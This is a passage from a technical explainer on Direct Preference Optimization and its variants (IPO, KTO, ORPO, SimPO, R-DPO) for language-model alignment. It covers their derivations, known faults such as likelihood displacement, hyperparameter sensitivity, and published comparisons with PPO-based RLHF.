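| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| +20 | −10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Every pair starts in the first row because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. By the fourth row, the pair has almost no further influence on training. In the last row, both completions are less probable than they were at the start, but the loss is the same as in the second row because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

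At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 3 requires a gap of 30 between the log-ratios, or a factor of about $10^{13}$ between the ratios themselves. Small changes per token can produce this gap because a log-ratio adds up over all the tokens of a completion. If both completions have 200 tokens, the gap reaches 30 when each token of the chosen completion becomes about 8% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 7% less probable.

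The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler baseline without it, which raises the log-probability of chosen completions and lowers that of rejected ones. The baseline produced meaningless text on summarization and dialogue. Log-probabilities have no lower bound, and nothing in the baseline slows the decrease for a rejected completion once the policy ranks the pair correctly.

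Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole completions, although the policy produces them token by token. The sum over tokens sits inside the sigmoid, so all the tokens in a pair share one weight. Suppose the rejected completion is "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 48, so 108". PPO's critic could try to locate the error, but DPO pushes down the log-probability of every token with the same coefficient, including the tokens in the correct first step. If the chosen completion begins with the same words, however, the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel exactly, and the update starts at the first token where the two differ. Pairs that differ only at the error therefore restore some of the precision lost by removing the critic.

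### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters:

| Task | Policy | Preference pairs | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review in a positive tone | GPT-2 Large | Six pairs for each of 25,000 openings, labeled by a sentiment classifier | The same classifier |
| Summarize a Reddit post | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project | GPT-4, and people in a smaller check |
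| Answer in a dialogue | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Human comparisons on 170,000 dialogues, collected by Anthropic | GPT-4 |

The film-review task has a known reward, the classifier's score, so one can plot the reward a policy earns against its KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's score instead of a learned reward model. With that reward and PPO's objective, an exact optimizer would earn the most reward possible at its divergence, so PPO's shortfall must come from its optimization rather than from errors in a reward model.

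In summarization, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, DPO's win rate held up better, while PPO's could fall to the level of the original GPT-J. Rafailov and colleagues then tested both models on news articles, which neither had been trained on. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

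With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the main results use a prompt that includes conciseness as a criterion. When people compared the summaries, they preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual person on 67% of these comparisons, and two people agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4 was therefore about as good as another human rater, but these agreement rates also show that many of the summaries were close in quality.

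The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence against PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each method's answers with the chosen answers in Anthropic's test data, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method that did better than the chosen answers. But they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model. As a stand-in for PPO, they drew 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with a single answer.

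The original DPO experiments involved very little tuning. The default settings were $\beta=0.1$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 64 pairs per batch, and only summarization used a different value, $\beta=0.5$. Getting decent results with so little tuning made DPO attractive to groups without OpenAI's engineering staff. Only later studies settled whether it matches well-tuned PPO on larger models.

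### When do DPO and RLHF share an optimum?

The derivation leads to the RLHF optimum under three conditions. People must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the preference pairs must cover the completions that matter, and training must reach the minimum of the loss with a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum. If the first two hold and there is enough data, the pairs determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, cite extensive work showing that maximum likelihood then finds the true parameters.

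*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), sorts preference-learning methods by their model of human choices, how they keep the policy near the reference model, and where the completions come from. PPO-based RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry model of human choices, but DPO's KL penalty is only implicit in its loss, and it trains on a fixed set of completions.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score and assumes that the log-odds of people preferring one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' scores. If people prefer P to Q 73% of the time and Q to R 73% of the time, each preference has log-odds of about 1. The log-odds for P over R must then be about 2, which means an 88% preference. If people actually prefer P to R only 75% of the time, no scores fit all three preferences, even though everyone could agree that P is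 best and R is worst. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) start from these log-odds in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* and prove that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error.

A group's preferences can also be cyclic even when each member's are consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) constructs the classic example for language models. Suppose three people rank three answers as PQR, QRP and RPQ. Two thirds of the group prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R and two thirds prefer R to P. No scoring can do better than to give all three answers the same score, so DPO would leave their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model.

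Datasets that pool many annotators surely violate the Bradley–Terry model, and this affects DPO and RLHF alike. RLHF's reward model relies on the same assumption and is trained with the same loss, so both methods have the same error. The claim that their shared optimum reflects what people want therefore fails.

**Coverage.** Here the two methods do part ways. Suppose that the only pairs for "What is 17 × 6?" compare A ("102") with C ("112"), that annotators choose A 73% of the time, and that $\beta$ is 1. The loss is lowest when A is 3.6 times as probable as C. These two policies both satisfy that:

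| | A | B | C | D | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Sensible policy | 0.549 | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.200 | 0.07 |
| Useless policy | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.980 | 1.49 |

The useless policy almost always answers "96", yet its DPO loss is exactly as low as the sensible policy's. PPO would sample "96" immediately, and both the reward and the KL penalty would count against it. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during the optimization leading to it. They also report a 2024 theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering whatever any candidate policy might produce, while online methods need coverage only of what the optimal policy produces.

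No real dataset meets the offline condition. A dataset typically contains two completions per prompt, out of $10^{470}$ or more possible ones. DPO works as well as it does because the model uses the same parameters for all completions and training starts from the reference model, so the policy tends to change in ways that make sense for similar text. This tendency is a property of neural networks that the derivation doesn't guarantee.

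The closed form for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but a network can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and completion. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limit alone can make DPO miss the RLHF optimum, even with unlimited and perfectly consistent data. DPO then finds the best fit that the network can express, and which fit is best depends on how often each pair occurs in the dataset.

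Their smallest example has three answers, P, Q and R, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts out uniform and has a single parameter, which raises P's probability and lowers Q's. Nearly all the data compare P with R. To fit these comparisons, DPO raises the parameter, making P more probable than R. At $\beta=2$, P rises from 33% to about 51%, while Q, the best answer, falls from 33% to about 19%. The average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.88. RLHF would first have learned all three rewards and then lowered the parameter.

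A language model is much less constrained than the model in this example. The analysis also assumes a large $\beta$ that keeps the policy close to the reference model, whereas Rafailov and colleagues mostly used 0.1. So the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The practical lesson is that the mix of comparisons in a preference dataset can affect the result even if every label is correct.

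Fully minimizing the DPO loss on a finite dataset is undesirable. Most pairs are labeled only once, so in the data the chosen completion wins every time. Wills and colleagues note that the optimal margin for a 100% preference is infinite. A flexible policy can therefore always lower the loss by pushing the log-ratios further apart, whatever the value of $\beta$. Training has to stop early, and the resulting policy depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data as well as on $\beta$. Later variants of DPO address this problem directly.

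*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth condition, that the optimal policy must make the chosen completion more probable than the rejected one. The optimum's log-odds between two completions are those of the reference model plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so if the reference model favors the rejected completion strongly enough, the optimum still favors it. But this applies equally to the RLHF optimum, and the algebra that leads from that optimum to DPO's loss holds whether or not the condition is met. This is therefore a limit of the objective that DPO and RLHF share, and it doesn't make their optima differ. It isn't always a defect either, since a long good answer will usually be less probable than a short bad one because it has more tokens.

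### What the switch made unnecessary

In each DPO training step, the policy and the reference model each compute the probabilities of the tokens in a batch of existing preference pairs' completions. The rest of the step is a subtraction, a sigmoid and one gradient update. At 7 billion parameters, the two models need 126 GB, by the same calculation that gave 252 GB for PPO. Since the completions never change, a team can also compute the reference probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model, which reduces the memory needed to 112 GB.

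DPO removes the critic, so practitioners no longer have to decide how to initialize it, how long to train it before the first policy update, or which $\lambda$ to use. It also removes the sampling loop, and with it the need for clipping ranges and fixed penalties for unfinished completions. No reward model has to run during training to score completions, and there are no scores to whiten. Gopalan and colleagues count variance reduction and control of answer length among the engineering chores of PPO-based RLHF. DPO's loss has no sampling noise to reduce, but answer length remains a problem because the preference pairs reflect annotators' taste for long answers.

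DPO made preference data more important. PPO itself needed only unlabeled prompts, but DPO needs a labeled pair of completions for every prompt, and it trains only on those completions. Existing knowledge about recruiting labelers and checking their agreement still applied, but the choice of which models should write the completions mattered much more.

DPO also keeps the reference model and the supervised fine-tuning that produces it. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the dataset's completions as the reference. If that model isn't available, as with Anthropic's dialogues, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen completions so that the reference resembles the source of the data.

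DPO users also still choose $\beta$, and its meaning is somewhat clearer because its effect no longer depends on how the code scales the rewards. In DPO, a one-point reward margin always stands for a 73% preference, so $\beta$ directly sets how far the log-ratios must move to express that preference. But users can no longer adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence at a target, because measuring that divergence requires completions from the current policy. PPO generates a new batch of these in every cycle, so its users can also read them when the reward curve looks too good, while DPO users have to generate completions separately to check the policy's output.

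## What faults did the DPO variants repair, and which repairs lasted?

From late 2023, researchers published repairs for several faults in DPO, including its tendency to push a pair's log-ratios ever further apart. Most repairs changed one or two terms of the loss, and most of the papers reported that the new loss beat DPO. Researchers are still adding variants, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 of them.

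### Near-certain preferences

Azar and colleagues' Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) keeps DPO's log-ratios but replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's loss is zero when the log-ratios are exactly 5 apart. If training has already moved them to +20 and −10, IPO would pull them back together, while DPO would still push them apart, though weakly. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes the argument for the change, which is that DPO fits certain or nearly certain preferences at the expense of the KL penalty. The early evidence was modest. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024),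 it came from a synthetic bandit problem, in which a policy picks one of several actions. DPO was prone to overfitting on this problem, and IPO could avoid it.

IPO controls only the gap between the two completions, so both can still drift far from their reference probabilities together. It also uses the same target for every pair, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen completion a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. A policy with zero IPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ halves that difference to 5, but the rejected completion is still about 150 times as probable as the chosen one. Users also have to check how a paper defines $\beta$, since Raheja and Pochhi write the loss with a target twice as large for the same $\beta$.

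A later repair takes account of how certain each preference is. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first completion, for instance from several annotators' votes, and trains on the least favorable value within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of it, where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $q=0.7$, $\rho=0.1$ and a policy that already favors the first completion, the loss uses 0.555 instead of 0.7, which discourages confidence about close calls. But when a pair has only a single yes-or-no label, as in the cases that motivated IPO, $q$ is either 0 or 1, and the method reduces to DPO unless the user softens the labels by hand.

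### Feedback without pairs

A chat product with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collects judgments of single completions, which DPO can't use. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each completion. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Its loss is $\lambda_y - v$, with

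$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell-z)\big) & \text{if the completion is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z-\ell)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the completion's log-ratio, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. The reference point $z$ estimates the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model, so a desirable completion counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds $z$.

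The two weights let a team compensate for having far more of one label than the other. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method matched or outperformed methods trained on pairs, but also concludes that no single loss is best in every setting. KTO is useful even if it doesn't beat DPO on paired data, because it can train on data that DPO would have to discard.

### One training stage instead of two

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), by Hong and colleagues, adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, and so does without a separate preference stage and a reference model:

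$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big)$$

In this formula $p$ is the geometric mean of the completion's token probabilities. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen completion, and the second raises that completion's odds relative to those of the rejected one. In the tests reported in *ORPO* (2024), a reward model consistently scored answers from ORPO-trained models higher than answers from models trained with supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, and ORPO's win rate against DPO grew with model size. Two ORPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored 11.33% and 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

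Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether merging the stages helps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The original one-stage ORPO reached 14.8%. Fine-tuning first and then applying only ORPO's second term raised the win rate to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

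The fine-tuning stage that ORPO had removed was therefore worth keeping, and it can work with little data. In another experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score with 5–10% of a set of 208,000 fine-tuning examples. Dropping the reference model did no comparable harm, except when fine-tuning data were very scarce. With 1–5% of the examples, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, generally did better than the other losses.

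### Generation probability and length

DPO scores a completion by its log-ratio, but a deployed model generates text according to its probabilities. In the earlier example, the reference log-probabilities were −60 for the chosen completion and −50 for the rejected one. If the model assigns them −58 and −51 after DPO, the log-ratios are +2 and −1, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Yet the rejected completion is still about 1,100 times as probable as the chosen one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that the rankings by log-ratio and by probability often disagree under DPO.

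Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), by Meng, Xia and Chen, drops the reference model and scores each completion by its average log-probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen completion's score should exceed the rejected one's. If the chosen completion in the example has 40 tokens and the rejected one 30, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.45 and −1.70, so SimPO ranks the chosen one first. As the example shows, this average isn't the probability of the whole text either, but it stops a completion from gaining or losing score simply by having more tokens.

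SimPO needs a much larger $\beta$ than DPO because its average log-probabilities per token differ by fractions, whereas DPO's whole-completion log-ratios can differ by tens. *SimPO* (2024) reports that a $\beta$ of 10 worked better in some settings, and concedes that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if the reference model ran separately.

R-DPO, from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), keeps the reference model and subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. This adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ inside the sigmoid of DPO's loss, so the policy learns less from wins that length might explain. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a chosen completion 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 1, and the pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen completion is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises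 to 0.73. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead makes the likelihoods in the loss less sensitive to length, and reports better results with outputs 10–40% shorter.

### Likelihood displacement

Another fault of DPO is that its loss can fall steadily while the chosen completion becomes less likely, because the loss does not constrain absolute probabilities. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and investigate which completions gain the lost probability.

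The first experiments used the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers. After DPO training to prefer "Yes" to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the probability shifted to harmless alternatives such as "yes". The result was worse for OLMo-1B, which was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

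The cause lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a vector, and each token's logit is the product of that vector with a vector belonging to the token. To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Whatever the two tokens share, such as negation, cancels out of this direction. Here is a made-up case with vectors of only two numbers, where the direction is (1, 1) and training takes one full step along it:

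| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| "Yes" | (1, 1) | +2 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The loss measures only how probable "No" is relative to "Never". That ratio rises from 6 to 44, but the model's answer changes to "Yes".

For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal vectors. It is the dot product of the two completions' summed vectors, minus the squared length of the chosen completion's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the log-probabilities of the chosen completions fell more in groups with higher CHES scores. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other did not predict the fall.

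In an experiment meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, DPO made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Test prompts showed similar drops.

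Adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answer prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. These results complicate the case for using pairs that differ only at an error, because the internal vectors of the two completions may be similar enough to cause displacement.

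Another repair changes how strongly the loss penalizes the rejected answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Guangchen Lan (2026) gives the example of a pair with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO treats the second answer simply as the loser, although it is nearly as good. Lan's MaPPO uses prior knowledge of the rewards to reweight the rejected answer, and improves results on three chat benchmarks. However, someone must supply those rewards, which DPO had made unnecessary.

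### Do the variants differ once tuned?

A new loss can easily seem better than DPO if its inventors tune it more carefully. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning matters for DPO alone. They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was 295 Elo points ahead of the worst, enough to win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

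Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses under the same conditions, with separate fine-tuning, at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. They had to add a $\beta$ to ORPO, which originally has none. When they used a 3-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, seven of the losses produced summaries that beat the reference summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons, and the eighth produced summaries that did so in 87%.

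A difference did appear on general instructions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which depend only on the difference between two completions' scores, won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with overlapping confidence intervals. Four other losses, which push each completion's score up or down separately, won 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, this one separated them best on every metric. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B, but it was not clear with the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

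Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the second group wastes capacity by shifting all of a prompt's scores together, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But those losses also reward raising the chosen completion's own probability, which should counteract displacement. The group's poorer results suggest that the drawback outweighs this protection in ordinary instruction following, where Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test R-DPO or KTO, which also scores completions separately.

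Li's study covers more losses but gives them less tuning. It trains Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs built from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and mostly measures accuracy on that benchmark. The table shows it beside the results from Arena-Hard:

| Loss | Arena-Hard, 8 billion (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | GSM8K, 1.5 billion (Li) | GSM8K, 7 billion (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
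| DPO | 19.0% | 49.8% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 19.1% | 52.4% | 81.4% |
| KTO | not tested | 50.5% | 80.2% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | 53.9% | not tested |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 38.2% | 85.8% |

Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models five times with each loss and found no variant significantly better than DPO after correcting for the 19 comparisons. This is limited evidence that the methods perform equally, because accuracy under DPO varied by more than two points from run to run and even ORPO's four-point lead was not statistically significant. The original code had a bug that kept the order of the training data the same across runs. After fixing it, Li retrained five methods, and DPO, IPO and KTO finished within 3.2 points of one another.

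SimPO probably came last at 1.5 billion parameters because of its settings. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, so the chosen completion reaches the target margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected one's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. No realistic pair has a gap that large, so the weight on each pair stays near 0.6 however well the policy ranks it. Training then resembles the unweighted baseline that produced meaningless text in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

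The same settings came first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes this partly to formatting, because SimPO's answers at that size followed the required format unusually well, while many correct answers from the supervised fine-tuned model did not. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another. The reversal is therefore weak evidence for using SimPO on large models, but it is a good reason not to choose a loss for them based on tests of small ones.

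### What stayed in use

Plain DPO outlasted most of its intended replacements. Mahadik and colleagues describe it as widely used in 2026, and took their main preference data from a DPO dataset that the Olmo project released in 2025. KTO also retains a use of its own. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, citing its tolerance of unbalanced labels as an advantage. Newer methods, including Lan's, still modify the IPO and SimPO losses. The case for one-stage ORPO is weaker, since its loss works better after separate fine-tuning.

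Much of what users learned about one loss, such as a good $\gamma$ for SimPO or $\lambda$ for ORPO, is of no use with another. Even DPO's own settings transfer poorly across model sizes and datasets. Among nine settings that Mahadik and colleagues tried at every model size, the best overall at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion. At 8 and 14 billion, the best setting for the Olmo data was the worst for UltraFeedback. Short trial runs on the target model were more informative. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90.

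Knowledge of the faults applies more widely, because a team can act on it without changing the main loss. It can drop pairs in which both answers are refusals, balance the lengths of chosen and rejected completions, or collect several votes on close calls. It can also avoid judging models by the loss curve. In Mahadik and colleagues' runs, validation loss barely correlated with benchmark results, and at 0.6 billion parameters the setting with the lowest validation loss produced the worst chat model. The loss curve doesn't show displacement either, but a separate plot of the chosen completions' log-probabilities does.

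## Is training on fixed preference pairs as good as reinforcement learning?

IPO, KTO, SimPO and the other variants changed DPO's loss but still trained on a fixed dataset, while PPO trains on completions newly generated by the policy. In early 2024 it was unclear how much this difference mattered. Models trained with DPO led many academic benchmarks, but ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reward models and PPO.

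### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two on chat and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new completions between rounds of training and a reward model or a set of software tests labels them. In these results, the chat models have 7 billion parameters and the programming models 34 billion:

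| Task and measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS: introductory problems solved within five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest: problems solved within ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

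In dialogue, PPO had a moderate lead over DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was far larger in programming. For CodeContest, a set of competition problems, the DPO model was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass through them, it wrote meaningless code and scored zero, well below the starting model. That looks more like a failed training run than the limit of what DPO can do. But iterative DPO also made the models worse, even though its labels came from running the programs and were nearly perfect.

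PPO's results depended heavily on how Xu and colleagues ran it. With batches of 64 and no normalization of the advantages, PPO cut the APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. A team that didn't know to make these changes would have found PPO much worse than iterative DPO, which may be why DPO did so well in academic comparisons. PPO also needed a capable starting model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored slightly below the supervised model on APPS.

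DPO was sensitive to its training data. In one safety experiment, DPO applied to a model fine-tuned on general instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. This last step made the model much less helpful.

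In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more datasets and found a smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, on five preference datasets and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The PPO models wrote out their reasoning more often on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain.

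The two studies' results differ partly because PPO had different information in each. In the programming tasks, PPO was rewarded according to whether each program passed tests, so it didn't depend on a learned reward. When both methods learn only from the same preference pairs, PPO has a modest advantage.

Ivison and colleagues also varied the other components of preference training. They rank preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts.

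| Change | Average over 11 benchmarks | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 | not compared here |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 → 62.2 | not compared here |
| Reward model of 13 billion to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 | 53.0% → 58.0% |
| Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO stage | 62.8 → 62.4 | 58.0% → 56.5% |

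The ranking depends on which changes count as typical. Few teams would choose the worst of the 14 datasets, and the best two were only 1.8 points apart. A team using the best one, UltraFeedback, had more to gain from switching to PPO than from switching to any other dataset in the study. But UltraFeedback comes with two kinds of labels. Averaging its separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty scored 0.7 points higher than using its single overall rating, which equals the average gain from PPO.

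The prompts mattered more when the goal was narrow. PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% using unlabeled questions from the benchmark's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. DPO can't use unlabeled questions. PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3 8B, averaging 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model, compared with 64.1 for DPO. (The paper's text gives the opposite order for Llama 3, but its scores are clear.) Adding the mixed prompts lowered PPO's average on Llama 3 to 58.9, so PPO's ability to train on extra prompts can also do harm.

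### Why the policy's own completions may help

PPO's advantage over DPO is puzzling because PPO's reward model is trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses. Scoring the policy's new completions with that reward model adds no new information about what people want.

One plausible explanation is that fresh samples expose the policy's current mistakes, which a fixed dataset may not contain, as in the earlier example of a policy that starts to answer "1002".

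Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of sampling by using the same IPO loss for online training, on fresh completions from the current policy, and offline training, on fixed pairs. The only difference was where the pairs came from. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, both to label the original pairs and to evaluate the results. The online runs had to rely on a smaller model trained on the larger model's labels. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

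On all four datasets, online training gave better policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies were better than the best offline ones. Tuning doesn't explain this, since Tang and colleagues tried several settings for offline training and only one for online. They then tested five other explanations:

- Coverage: perhaps online training simply sees more varied completions. They saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on these pairs in random order. This helped little, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. In the original order the same pairs reproduce the online run exactly, and a little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs seem to be most useful around the time when the policy would produce them.
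- Quality: perhaps the offline completions were too poor. But pairs written by a finished online policy, which was very good, produced policies only slightly better than the starting model.
- Ranking ability: perhaps offline policies are bad at telling good completions from bad ones. In fact they ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies did no better than chance and still wrote better answers.
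- The loss: perhaps the trouble lies in pushing rejected completions down. With a loss that only imitates the better of two completions, the gap remained on most datasets, although shuffled online data now closed it.
- Model size: the gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

Training on fixed pairs consistently worked better when at least one completion in each pair came from the supervised model that training starts from. Widening the quality gap between the two completions did not help by itself. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current systems.

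Fresh samples matter most when training has to move the policy far from the reference model's usual outputs. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built tasks in which the true reward depended only on length. When the reward favored very short answers, which the reference model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster the fresher its samples were. When the reward favored answers close to the average length of 203 tokens, freshness made almost no difference.

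Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on pairs sampled from the current policy and ranked by a reward model. This beat both offline DPO and PPO on the short-answer tasks. So DPO's loss can work very well with newly sampled data, and much of PPO's advantage in other comparisons may come from its sampling rather than its objective.

### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

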